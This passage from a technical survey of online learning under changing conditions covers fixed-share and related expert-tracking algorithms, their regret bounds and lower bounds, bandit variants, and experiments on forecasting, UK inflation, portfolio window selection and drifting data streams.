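Two layers of weights combine the predictions. The fast layer covers the stored sets and three windows of recent rows, and weights each by exp(−10 × its average logarithmic loss on the last labelled batch). This is Hedge restarted after every batch, so losses from earlier batches can't delay the shift of weight to an expert that predicts well again. The slow layer mixes the fast layer's prediction with the prediction from the most recent 1,000 rows, using Hedge with η = 1/2 and multiplying past losses by 0.9 after every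 batch.

The slow layer's regret against the 1,000-row window, with the same discount on past batches, is at most 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 at any time and for any data. The loss, half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, is mixable at η = 1/2. The telescoping argument therefore gives a bound without a √T term, and discounting doesn't weaken that bound. For general losses in [0,1], the discounted version of the fixed share bound in Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues is about 4.4 for two experts and the same discount.

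The guarantee of 1.39 is weak in practice. The discounted number of batches is at most 10, so the guarantee allows an average excess loss of 0.139 per batch, while the window's average loss on real data was 0.116. The largest regret Wu and colleagues observed on 33 development streams was 0.15. The guarantee also doesn't bound regret against a sequence of stored experts, which the m-of-N bounds cover.

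A second theorem concerns how much accuracy a model gains by recalling a stored expert instead of relearning. Suppose each stored set contains a single concept and the best expert leads clearly on every labelled batch. Then the gain is the average gap over the segment between the stored expert's accuracy and the model's learning curve, up to a term for the first batch. Recall therefore helps most when a concept takes many rows to learn and its segments are short. Wu and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three concepts that each appear three times. For the hardest concepts in 500-row segments, the gain predicted from learning curves measured beforehand was 10.4 points, and the observed gain was 8.6.

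The table gives average accuracy in percent. Reset discards all rows when a drift detector fires.

| Data | MICE | Reset | Last 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 artificial streams with controlled difficulty | 86.4 | 84.1 | 61.9 |
| 30 streams from standard generators | 95.0 | 94.8 | 87.6 |
| 29 real streams | 83.8 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| 9 streams of ransomware and network-intrusion data | 98.59 | 98.49 | 98.57 |

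The 29 real streams come from 13 sources, including electricity, insect-sensor, weather, airline and spam data. MICE was more accurate than the 1,000-row window on 24 of them and never more than 0.23 points worse. In a version with fixed 500-row segments, removing the stored sets lowered accuracy by only 0.35 points on the real streams, compared with 5.6 on the controlled ones. A 3,000-row window, which took about 40% of the computing time, beat that version on 21 of the 29. MICE was still 0.31 points ahead on average because it did much better on a few streams with sharp changes.

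Stored data can also mix two concepts. When Wu and colleagues shifted the concept boundaries by 200 rows, placing them inside the fixed segments, a gain of 3.1 points over reset became a loss of 3.7. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (2026) also warns that imperfect segmentation can leave the wrong data in storage even if a regime returns exactly. Its regret bound for each stretch between detected changes is of order √(L ln P) + ln P, where P is the size of the model pool and L is the best stored model's total loss on that stretch. So a returning regime improves the guarantee only if some stored model predicts it well.

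### When the best sequence loses little

A bound that grows with the comparator's loss instead of with T can be much smaller than the worst-case bound, even if no regime returns. Variable share, Herbster and Warmuth's second algorithm, achieves such a bound by making the amount of weight redistributed from each expert depend on that expert's loss. An expert with loss ℓ keeps the fraction (1 − α)^ℓ of its weight, so an expert with zero loss keeps all of it and an expert with loss 1 loses the fraction α, as in fixed share.

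In the proof, a round without a switch now adds ℓ ln(1/(1 − α)) to C instead of ln(1/(1 − α)). Summed over the whole sequence, this replaces the factor T − S with L, the total loss of the best sequence of experts. After a change, the new best expert gains weight only as the others incur losses, but until they do, the learner loses nothing by staying with them.

With k switches among N predictors, the extra loss is of order k ln N + k ln(L/k), where L is the total loss of the best sequence. The fixed share bound has the number of rounds, T, in place of L. For a million rounds, 249 switches and a best sequence that loses 0.01 per round, the second term is about 920, compared with about 2,070 for fixed share. The result requires a mixable loss, such as squared error, with values between 0 and 1.

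In the swap example under weighted-average loss, with the settings tuned for 1,000 rounds, fixed share loses 26 and variable share about 27. If each half lasts 50,000 rounds instead of 500 and the settings stay the same, fixed share loses about 233, nearly all of it in the quiet stretches, while variable share still loses about 27. Resetting α for the longer sequence would reduce fixed share's loss to about 43.

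Bousquet and Warmuth apply the same idea to mixing past weights and report lower losses in their experiments, but they have no proof that it improves the bound.

For general losses in [0,1], Lu and Zhang replace T under the square root. Earlier work by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had given a bound of order √(S L ln(NT/S)) + S ln(NT/S). Lu and Zhang replace L with L₂, the sum of the squared losses of the best sequence. Their algorithm combines the floor of S/(NT) described earlier with an update that multiplies weights by 1 − ηℓ instead of exp(−ηℓ). Its shifting regret is at most

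η L₂ + S ln(NT/S)/η + 3S/2, for η up to 1/2.

L₂ is never larger than L. It is a tenth of L if the best sequence loses 0.1 in every round, and equal to L if every loss is 0 or 1. For the swap, L₂ = 0 and the bound is 31, compared with 68 for fixed share.

For the million rounds with ten experts and 250 segments, the second-order bound is about 10,700 if the best sequence loses 0.1 per round, while fixed share's bound is 38,000 whatever the losses. The second-order bound is smaller when the best sequence's average squared loss is below about 0.13, or a steady loss of 0.37 per round. Above that, its larger constants make it worse. The best η also depends on L₂, which the learner doesn't know beforehand. Lu and Zhang describe removing the need to know L₂ as an open problem even for static regret.

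Lu and Zhang's other algorithm needs losses that change slowly, but they can be large. Like the method of Wei and colleagues, it uses each round's losses as its forecast for the next round. Its bound replaces L₂ with P, the sum over rounds of the largest squared change in any expert's loss. If losses stay near 0.5 and change by at most 0.01 per round, P is at most 100 over the same million rounds. With the best η, the bound is then about 1,300, compared with about 51,800 for the second-order bound. A version of the algorithm finds η by halving it whenever the changes observed so far make it too large.

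Noise removes this advantage. For the two experts whose losses are fair coin flips, P is about 750,000, and with ten experts the same P would give a bound of about 89,000, more than twice fixed share's.

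## How much more does tracking cost than a static guarantee?

The guarantees so far differ in what they compare the learner with and what the learner has to know. The table gives their values for ten experts, 10,000 rounds and one change of the best expert, halfway through. The last column gives the bounds for a learner who prepares for a switch that doesn't happen.

| Method | Comparator | The learner must know | Order of the bound | One switch | No switch |
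|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | one expert | T | √(T ln N) | 107 | 107 |
| Hedge, restarted at known change times | S segments | the change times | √(S T ln N) | 152 | 152 |
| Fixed share | S segments | S and T | √(S T ln(NT/S)) | 272 | 166 |
| Periodic restarts | S segments | S and T | (S T² ln N)^(1/3) | 730 | 480 |
| All-interval method | S segments, for every S at once | nothing | √(S T ln(NT)) | 908 | 445 |

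The restart period is K = 500. The all-interval method is AdaNormalHedge with a new copy of every expert in each round. Its figure of 908 is the sum of its bounds for the two halves, 313 and 595. Hedge's bound of 107 holds only against a single expert, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures in its column.

### Why a larger bound can mean a smaller loss

Regret is the learner's loss minus the comparator's loss, so the learner's loss is at most the comparator's loss plus the regret bound. Suppose expert A loses 0.2 per round for the first 5,000 rounds and 0.6 per round for the next 5,000. Expert B loses 0.6 and then 0.2, and the other eight experts always lose 0.5. The best single expert then loses 4,000 in total, while A followed by B loses 2,000.

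Hedge therefore guarantees a total loss of at most 4,107. The guarantee is 2,152 with known change times, 2,272 for fixed share, 2,730 for periodic restarts and 2,908 for the all-interval method. The all-interval method has the largest regret bound, but its guarantee is still 1,199 below Hedge's. The actual losses are about 4,040 for Hedge and about 2,100 for fixed share.

Hedge has a better guarantee than the tracking methods when the experts hardly differ. If A and B are the two best experts, differ by g in every round and swap places halfway, the two-segment comparator beats the best single expert by 5,000g. Fixed share's guarantee is better than Hedge's once g exceeds 0.033. The threshold is about 0.125 for periodic restarts and 0.16 for the all-interval method.

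### A lower bound from S separate blocks

No learner can guarantee regret of smaller order than √(S T ln N) when tracking S segments. The proof applies the static lower bound to each of the S segments.

If every expert's loss in each round of a block of D rounds is 0 or 1, decided by independent fair coin flips, then every learner has an expected loss of D/2 over the block. Each expert's total loss also has mean D/2, with standard deviation √D/2. When D and the number of experts N are both large, the luckiest expert's total is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean. The learner's expected regret is therefore about √(D ln N / 2), which matches Hedge's upper bound.

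Now divide the T rounds into S blocks of T/S rounds and flip new coins throughout. The learner still expects to lose T/2, and earlier blocks give no information about later ones. The comparator may follow the luckiest expert of each block, so its advantage is

S × √((T/S) ln N / 2) = √(S T ln N / 2).

This equals the bound for Hedge with known change times, so even the constant in that method's bound is optimal when N and T/S are large. With ten experts, the luckiest is on average about 1.54 standard deviations ahead of the mean, less than the large-N approximation of √(2 ln 10) ≈ 2.15. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected loss is 5,000 for every learner, about 4,923 for the best single expert, and about 4,891 for the best pair of experts, one for each half. So no learner can guarantee a shifting regret below 109 in the example, and fixed share's bound of 272 is at most 2.5 times the best possible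 bound.

*Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) uses the same repetition for a learner whose choices must reveal little about the data from any single round. The static lower bound on the regret added by privacy is (ln N)/ε, where a smaller ε means stricter privacy. Each of the S phases uses its own N/S experts, so the total added regret is at least of order S ln(N/S)/ε.

### The part of the logarithm that pays for unknown switch times

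Fixed share's bound is √(TC/2), where C is the sum of 4.6 for the unknown experts and 10.2 for the unknown switch times. Without the 10.2, the bound would be 152, the same as when the switch times are known. About 9.2 of the 10.2 is ln 9,999, because a single switch can come after any of 9,999 rounds. The other 1.0 arises because fixed share also allows for no switch or several switches.

Running Hedge over all 899,920 sequences with at most one switch avoids most of that 1.0, but the bound is still 262. Nearly all of the gap between 152 and 272 therefore comes from not knowing when the switch happens.

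The gap narrows as the pool of experts grows, because identifying the right expert becomes the larger part of the problem. For a million rounds and 250 segments, fixed share's bound is 2.2 times the bound for known change times when there are ten experts, and 1.3 times when there are a million.

The coin-flip lower bound holds even for a learner who knows where the blocks begin, so it doesn't prove that the extra regret from unknown switch times is unavoidable. Lu and Zhang remark that fixed share's order can't be improved in general, but they don't prove it. The orders √(S T ln N) and √(S T ln(NT/S)) agree when N is at least about T/S, since ln(NT/S) is then at most 2 ln N.

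A learner who wants low regret on every interval cannot avoid the larger logarithm. Daniely and Mansour (2019) prove in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* that every learner has regret of order √(L ln(NT)) on some interval of some length L, even though a learner who knew the interval could achieve order √(L ln N). The main part of the proof uses two experts whose losses in each round are (0, 1), (1, 0) or (½, ½).

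Suppose that a learner's regret is at most √(L log₂ T)/100 on every interval of length L. On a block of log₂ T rounds, its regret is then at most M = (log₂ T)/100. Let *a* be the most that the learner can lose on the block beyond half of the block's length, and let its purse be *a* plus the amount by which its loss so far is below half the number of rounds played. If the learner puts a weight of ½ + x on one expert, it risks x, because the adversary can give that expert loss 1 and the other loss 0, then give both experts loss ½ for the rest of the block. So x can't exceed the purse, and the purse can at most double in each round.

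If one expert is right for 4M rounds in a row, equal weights would give a regret of 2M, so the learner must win at least M to stay within its limit. This requires a × 2^(4M) ≥ M. The adversary can therefore make the learner lose half of every block plus at least M × 2^(−4M). Over all T/log₂ T blocks, the excess adds up to at least T^(24/25)/100. The better expert loses at most T/2, so for large T the learner's regret exceeds its supposed guarantee of √(T log₂ T)/100. (The paper prints the exponent as 24/100, which would give no contradiction.) The excess arises because a learner that can react to a run of a few dozen rounds must also react to many runs that end sooner.

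### If nothing changes

For one expected switch, preparing for change is fairly cheap. Fixed share's bound without a switch is 166, against 107 for Hedge.

Tuning fixed share for more switches raises its regret bound even if the switches never happen. With settings for 100 segments, the bound is 1,982 if the changes occur. If they don't, it is 1,119, about ten times Hedge's bound. Combining plain Hedge and fixed share through a second layer of Hedge avoids most of the increase when nothing changes. The second layer adds at most 59, so the bounds become 166 without changes and 2,041 with them.

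Daniely and Mansour reduce the extra loss against a chosen base algorithm to at most 1 over the whole sequence. Their combiner keeps a running total of how much less a challenger has lost than the base, and shrinks this total slightly in every round. The challenger gets no weight while the total is zero or negative. Its weight starts near zero and grows as the total rises, so losses from following the challenger mostly cancel earlier gains.

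With Hedge as the base and fixed share as the challenger, the static bound rises only from 107 to 108, and the penalty when nothing changes no longer grows with T. However, the regret against the challenger is larger, at most about √(64 T ln T), or 2,430 for 10,000 rounds, so the shifting bound is far worse than the one for the simple combination.

To get a guarantee on all intervals at once, Daniely and Mansour chain this combiner over about log₂ T copies of fixed share, tuned to interval lengths of T, T/2, T/4 and so on. The regret is then of order √(L ln(NT)) on every interval of L rounds, and on the whole sequence it exceeds Hedge's only by a logarithmic factor and a constant. The order stays the same if the learner incurs a constant added loss for each change of expert. This is surprising, because a learner with low regret on every interval may have to move very often. If the better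 of two experts changes every T^(1/10) rounds, the learner must shift most of its weight about T^(9/10) times, which is far more than √T. Its gains from following the changes offset the added losses.

### When the learner sees only its own loss

Combining a static and a tracking algorithm works because the learner sees what each would have lost. Under bandit feedback, the learner has to follow an algorithm to test it, and testing a bad algorithm adds to the learner's loss.

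With N options, the best static regret rate is √(NT). If the losses change S − 1 times, the best dynamic rate is √(SNT). EXP3.S, a version of fixed share that works with estimated losses, can reach either rate, but each requires different settings. In the bandit example of Wei and colleagues, option 1 always has loss ½, and option 2 has loss 1 but may drop to 0. With T = 1,000,000 and S = 100, trying option 2 in 0.1% of the rounds adds about 500 to the regret, but the learner then needs about 1,000 rounds on average to notice that option 2 has become good. Trying it in 1% of the rounds cuts the delay to 100 rounds but adds 5,000 to the regret, which is too much for a static regret of order √T = 1,000.

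An earlier method handles both cases by choosing among differently tuned copies of EXP3.S according to their losses. Its static regret is of order N^(1/4) T^(3/4). For two options and a million rounds, that is about 38,000, compared with 1,400 for the best static rate.

A bandit learner can't achieve optimal static and dynamic regret at the same time when the adversary can react to its choices. Teodor Marinov and Julian Zimmert proved this in 2021 with three options and noisy losses. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) shows that it also holds with two options and noiseless losses, even if the learner knows S.

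Their adversary uses the two options above and divides the rounds into S/2 epochs of 2T/S rounds. It knows the learner's algorithm but not its random choices, so it can compute the expected number of times the learner will try option 2 in the coming epoch. It compares this number with a threshold n.

- If the learner expects at least n tries, the adversary changes nothing. Each try costs the learner ½ more than option 1, so the epoch adds at least n/2 to the static regret.
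- If the learner expects fewer than n tries, the adversary picks the window of W rounds in which it expects the fewest tries, and lowers option 2's loss to 0 there. When the learner tries option 2 in this window, the adversary immediately raises the loss back to 1.

With nW = T/S, each epoch contains 2n separate windows, so the window with the fewest expected tries has fewer than ½. The learner therefore misses that window completely with probability at least ½, in which case it loses W/2 more than the best option. If it finds the window, it gains only ½ on option 1 before the loss goes back up.

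Over the S/2 epochs, either the static regret is of order Sn or the dynamic regret is of order SW, and Sn × SW = S² × T/S = ST. No learner can reach both optimal rates, √T and √(ST), because their product is only T√S. Leaving out constants, for a million rounds and S = 100, a learner with a static regret of 1,000 must have a dynamic regret of at least 100,000, which is ten times the optimum. To reach the optimal dynamic regret of 10,000, it must accept a static regret of at least 10,000.

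### Losses fixed in advance

The proof depends on the adversary being able to remove the good losses as soon as the learner finds them. If the adversary must fix all the losses beforehand, a learner that finds the window can stay in it and gain ½ per round over option 1. This lowers its static regret enough to make up for the rounds it spent searching.

Qian and Wei first work this out for the same two options, with √T epochs of √T rounds. Each epoch contains one window of unknown length L, at most half the epoch, in which option 2 has loss 0. The learner chooses between two strategies for the epoch:

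- Stay with option 1. The static regret is 0 and the dynamic regret is L/2.
- Explore, which means trying option 2 with probability T^(−1/4) in each round, staying with it from the first loss of 0 until its loss returns to 1, and then playing option 1. The expected static regret is at most T^(1/4) − L/2 and the expected dynamic regret is at most T^(1/4).

With a million rounds, each epoch has 1,000 rounds and T^(1/4) is about 32. If L = 400, staying gives a dynamic regret of 200, while exploring gives at most 32 and a static regret of at most −168. If L = 20, staying gives a dynamic regret of 10, while exploring could add 22 to the static regret. A learner who knew L would explore when L exceeds 2T^(1/4), or about 63 rounds. Its static regret would never exceed 0, and its dynamic regret would be at most T^(1/4) per epoch, or T^(3/4) in total. This total has the optimal order here because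 the losses change about 2√T times.

The learner doesn't know L, so Qian and Wei use Blackwell approachability, a method for keeping several running totals low at once. The learner puts a weight on each of the two regrets and chooses the probability of exploring so that the weighted sum stays small whatever L is. A larger L makes staying worse and exploring better, and the right probability makes the two effects cancel. At equal weights, the learner explores in about 9% of the epochs. After each epoch in which it explores, it estimates L from its rounds on option 2 and raises the weight of the regret that is growing too fast. If its dynamic regret is high, it explores more often.

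In this example, the static regret is of order √T, or 1,000 for a million rounds, and the dynamic regret is of order T^(3/4), or 32,000. Against the reactive adversary, no learner can keep the static regret below the order of 5,600 while also keeping the dynamic regret below the order of 178,000.

The general algorithm handles N options and divides the T rounds into √(T/N) epochs of √(NT) rounds each. With high probability, its static regret against each option is of order √(NT) and its dynamic regret is of order √(SNT), up to logarithmic factors, if the learner knows S and the losses are noiseless.

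The algorithm needs noiseless losses for its exploring epochs. In these epochs, the learner tries every option once, then plays mostly the best one and samples the others, giving fewer tries to those that looked worse. A single loss that differs from the recorded value proves that something has changed. If the losses were noisy, the learner would need many tries to tell a change from bad luck, which Qian and Wei point out would make the static regret too large.

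### Every number of switches at once

*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) removes both restrictions. It gives one algorithm whose expected shifting regret is of order √(SNT) ln⁴ T for every S at once, without needing to know S, for any losses in [0,1] that the adversary fixes in advance. This settles a question that Peter Auer, Pratik Gajane and Ronald Ortner left open in 2019.

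The algorithm starts EXP3.S at a low learning rate, which suits a comparator that never switches, and looks for signs that the rate is too low. It doesn't estimate S or look for the switch times. In each round, it flips a fair coin to decide whether EXP3.S plays and learns as usual or the round is a test. In a test round, the algorithm moves a little probability towards options that have recently done better than EXP3.S on some block whose length is a power of two. The observed loss gives an unbiased estimate of how much the move reduced the expected loss.

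The algorithm adds up these estimates as a credit and, when the credit reaches 4NTη, restarts EXP3.S with its learning rate η doubled. A higher rate increases the regret against a comparator that doesn't switch, but the algorithm raises the rate only after the tests have saved enough loss to cover the increase. If the environment doesn't change, the tests save little and the rate stays low. Every test begins with a weight of T/(T + 1) on following EXP3.S, so the many unsuccessful tests add little regret.

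Zhang's guarantee covers the total regret over the whole sequence, so the regret on a short stretch can still be large. It is therefore consistent with the earlier proof that no learner can have low regret on every interval under bandit feedback.

The algorithm is far from practical use. For a million rounds, ln⁴ T is about 36,000, so the bound exceeds the number of rounds. The tests can move only a fraction (log₂ T + 1)/(8 ln T)² of the probability, and with ten options the expected credit can't reach the first threshold until T is about 10¹⁴. In shorter runs, the learning rate almost certainly stays at its initial value.

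## What do experiments on drifting data show?

Few experiments measure regret against a changing comparator. Most measure the error of a whole forecasting system, and the weighting rule is only one part of it. The useful evidence therefore usually comes from ablations, in which researchers change one part and keep the rest the same.

### How much of OneNet's gain comes from the weights

Zhang and colleagues tested OneNet on four datasets. Two contain oil temperature and power load, one hourly weather in the United States, and one the electricity use of 321 clients. Each system trains on the first quarter of a series and keeps updating while it forecasts the rest, 1, 24 or 48 steps ahead. Over these 12 tasks, OneNet's mean squared error was 0.747, which is 53.1% lower than the 1.594 of FSNet, an earlier method for updating a forecasting network online.

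OneNet combines FSNet with a variant that forecasts each variable from only that variable's history. The ablation keeps both networks and changes how the system weights them. "Learned weights" come from a small network trained on the latest forecasts and outcomes. OneNet adds these weights to Hedge's weights.

| Weighting | All 12 tasks | Electricity clients | Other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
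| FSNet alone | 1.594 | 5.41 | 0.322 |
| Equal weights | 0.918 | 2.87 | 0.268 |
| Hedge | 0.797 | 2.34 | 0.282 |
| Learned weights only | 0.778 | 2.25 | 0.286 |
| OneNet (Hedge plus learned weights) | 0.747 | 2.21 | 0.260 |

Equal weights achieved 80% of the total reduction in error, Hedge added 14%, and the learned weights added the remaining 6%. Hedge beat equal weights on only four of the 12 tasks. Two of those were the electricity forecasts 24 and 48 steps ahead, where errors are so large that they dominate the average. On the three datasets other than electricity, Hedge's error was 5% higher than with equal weights.

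The size of the errors may also explain this pattern. Hedge changes the logarithm of the ratio of two predictors' weights by η times the difference in their squared errors, and Zhang and colleagues use η = 0.01 on every dataset. The electricity errors are roughly ten times larger than the others, so the same η moves the weights much faster on that dataset.

In the full OneNet system, raising Hedge's learning rate η from 0.0001 to 0.1 changed the error at 48 steps by at most 2% on any dataset, which suggests that most of the adjustment comes from the learned weights.

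Hedge's theorem doesn't predict the largest gain in the table. It limits how much worse the combination can do than the best single network, but averaging two forecasts can beat both if their errors partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues don't report the second network's error on its own, so we can't compare the combination directly with the best single network for this result. They do report both errors for a simpler pair of networks, and the combination beat both on 10 of the 12 tasks. Adding a third network to that pair lowered the average error from 1.253 to 1.178 but raised the error on six tasks.

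The restart rule that Zhang and colleagues analyse is missing from the comparison, so their experiments provide no evidence about K.

### When the labels arrive late

In the experiments above, the system receives every value in the forecast window immediately after making the forecast. With a 48-step window that moves forward one step per round, the networks have therefore already trained on 47 of the 48 future values they must forecast next.

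Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with outcomes that arrive only once the window has passed. OneNet's average error rose from 0.747 to 1.883 and FSNet's from 1.594 to 4.919. PatchTST, a much simpler system, had a lower average error than both on the same tasks, at 1.619. It is a transformer network that models each variable separately, and Zhang and colleagues trained it once and never updated it. OneNet was still more accurate than PatchTST on eight of the 12 tasks, but less accurate on all three electricity tasks. The delayed test doesn't include equal weights or Hedge alone, so it can't show whether adaptive weighting still helps.

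In theory, the regret bound grows with the square root of the delay. If the outcome of each forecast arrives h rounds later, a learner can run h copies of Hedge in rotation, so that copy 1 handles rounds 1, h + 1, 2h + 1 and so on. Each copy then receives its previous outcome before its next turn, and its static regret over T/h rounds is at most √((T/h) ln N / 2). The total regret of the h copies is at most √(h T ln N / 2), which for a delay of 24 rounds is 4.9 times the bound without delay.

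A learner whose feedback arrives h rounds late also can't react to a change for h rounds. If the new regime lasts no longer than that, the weights shift only after it has ended.

### Fixed share for UK inflation

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest delays of these experiments, with forecasts of monthly UK inflation 1 to 24 months ahead. It combines three experts. The univariate expert uses only past inflation, the macro expert applies boosted decision trees to 36 economic series, and the micro expert applies the same method to 1,452 statistics on the distribution of individual price changes.

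The learner keeps one set of weights for each horizon, with α = 0.02 and η = 0.5. It updates the weights when a month's inflation figure arrives, using the absolute errors of the forecasts made h months earlier. To forecast h months ahead, it then applies the share step h times without any loss step:

w = (1 − α)^h v + (1 − (1 − α)^h)/N.

This follows from the Bayesian interpretation of fixed share. The best expert may have changed during the h months for which the learner has no evidence, so the weights should move towards equality. At 24 months, the formula spreads 38% of the weight equally among the experts. Even an expert with a perfect record can then have at most 74% of the weight, and the worst expert keeps about 13%.

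The mean absolute errors, in percentage points of monthly inflation and averaged over the 24 horizons, are:

| Forecast | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Univariate | 0.159 | 0.483 |
| Macro | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Micro | 0.198 | 0.412 |
| Fixed share | 0.161 | 0.402 |

The univariate expert was best before 2020 and worst afterwards, and the combination was close to the best expert in both periods. Herbster and Warmuth designed fixed share for cases like this, where the best expert changes. The combination's error was slightly lower than the error from using the univariate expert through 2019 and the micro expert from 2020. At individual horizons after 2020, the combination beat all three experts in 13 of 24 cases.

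The results in the main text do not include plain Hedge or an equal-weight average, and either could have done well. Between 2015 and 2019 the univariate expert led the micro expert by only about 2.3, because their errors differ so little from month to month. At η = 0.5, Hedge would give the univariate expert about three times the micro expert's weight, and the micro expert would take about 32 months after 2020 to catch up. This delay would be far shorter than in the swap example, where the lead was 500. At 12 months ahead, fixed share's average weight on the micro expert rose only from 0.32 to 0.36, so an equal-weight average is the obvious missing baseline.

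Chen and colleagues tested whether adding the third expert helped. After 2020, it reduced the combined error at 19 of the 24 horizons, and by 2.9% on average. Before 2020, it made little difference at most horizons but raised the error by 9% to 10% at 22 to 24 months. In the regret bound, a third expert adds only ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.4 to C for each segment. In practice, it did more harm at long horizons, probably because the repeated share steps force the learner to keep using a poor expert.

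With so few rounds, the theorem guarantees very little in this application. One-month forecasts have no delay, and if their absolute errors stay below 1 percentage point, the fixed-share regret bound for 215 months and one switch is about 34 percentage points, or 0.16 per month. That is more than the univariate expert's average error of 0.14 at that horizon before 2020. At longer horizons, the bound also requires η to shrink like 1/√h, but Chen and colleagues use η = 0.5 throughout.

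The choice of experts relies on hindsight. Each expert's settings come from the 48 most recent errors available at the time, which is fair. But the statistical test for including the micro expert uses all the data from January 2007 to November 2024, including the years that the results depend on. The micro expert was worse than the univariate one at every horizon in 2015–2019, so a forecaster applying the test at the end of 2019 might well have left it out.

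### Trading costs and the choice of window

An investor who estimates returns from past prices has to choose how many days of prices to use. *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (Liu and Hsieh, 2026) treats eight windows, from 5 to 126 trading days, as experts. Each expert recommends a portfolio, and the learner holds the weighted average of the eight. Every trade costs 0.1% of the amount traded.

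Charging each expert for its own trades doesn't cover all of the learner's trading costs. Two experts that each hold a different stock and never trade incur no costs, but a learner that moves all its weight from one to the other sells one stock and buys the other, which costs 2c at a cost rate of c. Liu and Hsieh prove that the extra cost in a round is at most c times the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, and this example shows that the constant can't be smaller.

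Fixed share limits how much the weights change in each round. If the experts' losses, including their trading costs, differ by at most R in a round, the loss step changes the weights by at most ηR in total and the share step by at most 2α(1 − 1/N). The trading cost therefore adds terms of order ηcRT and αcT to the regret bound. A learner with high trading costs should choose a smaller η and a sharing rate slightly below the switching frequency, because sharing causes trades.

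If the loss before costs varies over a range of 0.1, which corresponds to daily returns between −5% and 5%, a cost rate of 0.1% raises the tuned bound by about 6%, and a rate of 1% would raise it by about 55%.

Liu and Hsieh also use a simulated market in which the useful window changes abruptly from 63 days to 5 days halfway through its 2,000 days. Fixed share moved its weight to the new best window faster than Hedge, as the theory predicts, but Hedge did better on historical prices. The table gives cumulative returns in percent after costs.

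| Strategy | Dow Jones stocks, March 2021 to February 2024 | S&P 500 stocks, January 2020 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single window | 98.4 (5 days) | 1,912.9 (126 days) |
| Money split equally among the eight windows at the start | 40.8 | 645.1 |
| Hedge | 21.2 | 567.2 |
| Fixed share | 17.7 | 461.5 |
| Worst single window | 1.2 (21 days) | 256.1 (5 days) |

The five-day window was the best in one sample and the worst in the other, so choosing a window from past performance would have been risky. But fixed share returned less than Hedge in both samples, and both returned less than an investor who opened eight accounts, one per window, and never moved money between them. (That row is the average of the eight windows' returns.)

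The eight accounts are a form of Hedge. If an account's loss is the negative logarithm of its daily growth factor, its share of the total wealth is exactly Hedge's weight at η = 1. The investor's loss is then the mix loss, so by the ln N bound, the investor ends with at least one eighth of what putting all the money in the best account would have produced. The investor doesn't need to trade between accounts to update the weights, because the shares change as the accounts grow.

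Liu and Hsieh instead use the negative daily profit as the loss, with η and α tuned to the worst case. The weights stayed almost uniform in both samples, so neither algorithm followed any window closely. One reason is that they tune fixed share for a number of switches that grows slightly more slowly than T, rather than estimating how often the best window changes. For the roughly 750 days of the Dow Jones sample, their formula allows up to about 60 switches, or one every 12 or 13 days. Without trading costs, the matching sharing rate would be about 8% per day, and within a month this would erase most of what the learner has found out.

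The worst-case bound guarantees little over such a period. When daily losses vary over a range of 0.1, Hedge's static bound for eight experts and 750 days is about 2.8, or 280 percentage points of summed daily returns. Hedge's actual shortfall against the five-day window was about 55 points, which is consistent with the theorem, as almost any result would be.

Each sample is a single price history, and Liu and Hsieh present the returns as an illustration. For the S&P 500, they removed every stock that entered or left the index during the period, which an investor in 2020 couldn't have done. This probably inflates the returns of every method in that column, including the single windows.

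### Restarts triggered by a change

When a drift detector triggers the restarts, a late alarm adds to the regret. Suppose every change triggers an alarm within d rounds, and the learner restarts Hedge at R alarms in total, including false ones. Between two alarms, the comparator follows one expert and then, for at most d rounds, its successor. Hedge's static bound against the old expert therefore gives

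shifting regret ≤ √((R + 1) T ln N / 2) + (S − 1) d,

if η suits the length of each block. In the example with ten experts, a million rounds and 250 segments, this is below fixed share's bound of 38,000 as long as the detector has no false alarms and a delay of at most 84 rounds. With three false alarms for every true one, the delay must be below about 16 rounds. On the real streams in the recurring-drift study, resetting at every alarm gave lower accuracy than simply keeping the last 1,000 rows.

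Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Polyhedral Instability Governs Regret in Online Learning*, study a setting where the structure of the problem shows when to restart. A learner repeatedly picks a route through a network, or a similar combination of parts. The set of mixed choices divides into regions, and the loss is linear within each region. The learner runs Hedge over the corner points of the current region and restarts when the region changes. With R changes over T rounds and at most V corners per region, the theorem gives regret of order √((1 + R) T ln V), the same rate as restarting at known change times.

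Experiments on shortest-path problems with up to 705,432 routes and 50,000 rounds tested the predicted regret rate. Regret followed the predicted curve on five grid sizes, with one constant fitted for each size. This supports the dependence on the number of changes but not the constant in the bound. The theory also predicts when restarting stops being worthwhile, because the bound for gradient descent depends on the number of edges d and not on the number of changes. The predicted crossover is at about d/ln N changes, where N is the number of routes. For the largest grid, with 264 edges, that is about 20 changes in 50,000 rounds. In the experiments, gradient descent became competitive when changes were frequent.

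However, the theorem's comparator is too strong. Li and colleagues measure dynamic regret, which is proportional to T for every learner when two options in one region have coin-flip losses. The region can stay the same throughout, and the theorem's bound is then only of order √T. The restart argument supports the bound for shifting regret, which compares the learner with the best corner in each stretch between changes.

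Li and colleagues also propose a softer restart. When the region changes, corners in both the old and new regions keep most of their weight, and every corner of the new region gets at least a small weight. This amounts to applying a share step only at the alarms. Its bound has the same order as that of a full reset, but it depends on the number of restarts the learner observes, which can exceed the number of changes in the best choices.

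### Retrained experts, large losses and tuned settings

In all three applications the experts change over time. Zhang and colleagues update their networks after each round, or after each forecast window when labels are delayed. Chen and colleagues refit their models every month on the last ten years of data, and Liu and Hsieh re-estimate their portfolios every day. The regret bounds still hold because they depend only on the recorded losses. But a bound against the best expert does not guarantee that retraining has made that expert perform well.

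If a system trains two networks on the error of their weighted average, the gradient that reaches each network is proportional to its weight. A network with a weight near zero almost stops learning, and its forecasts become outdated. Hedge's regret bound would still hold, but the networks it compares the learner against would get worse along with the learner. OneNet avoids this by training each network on its own error.

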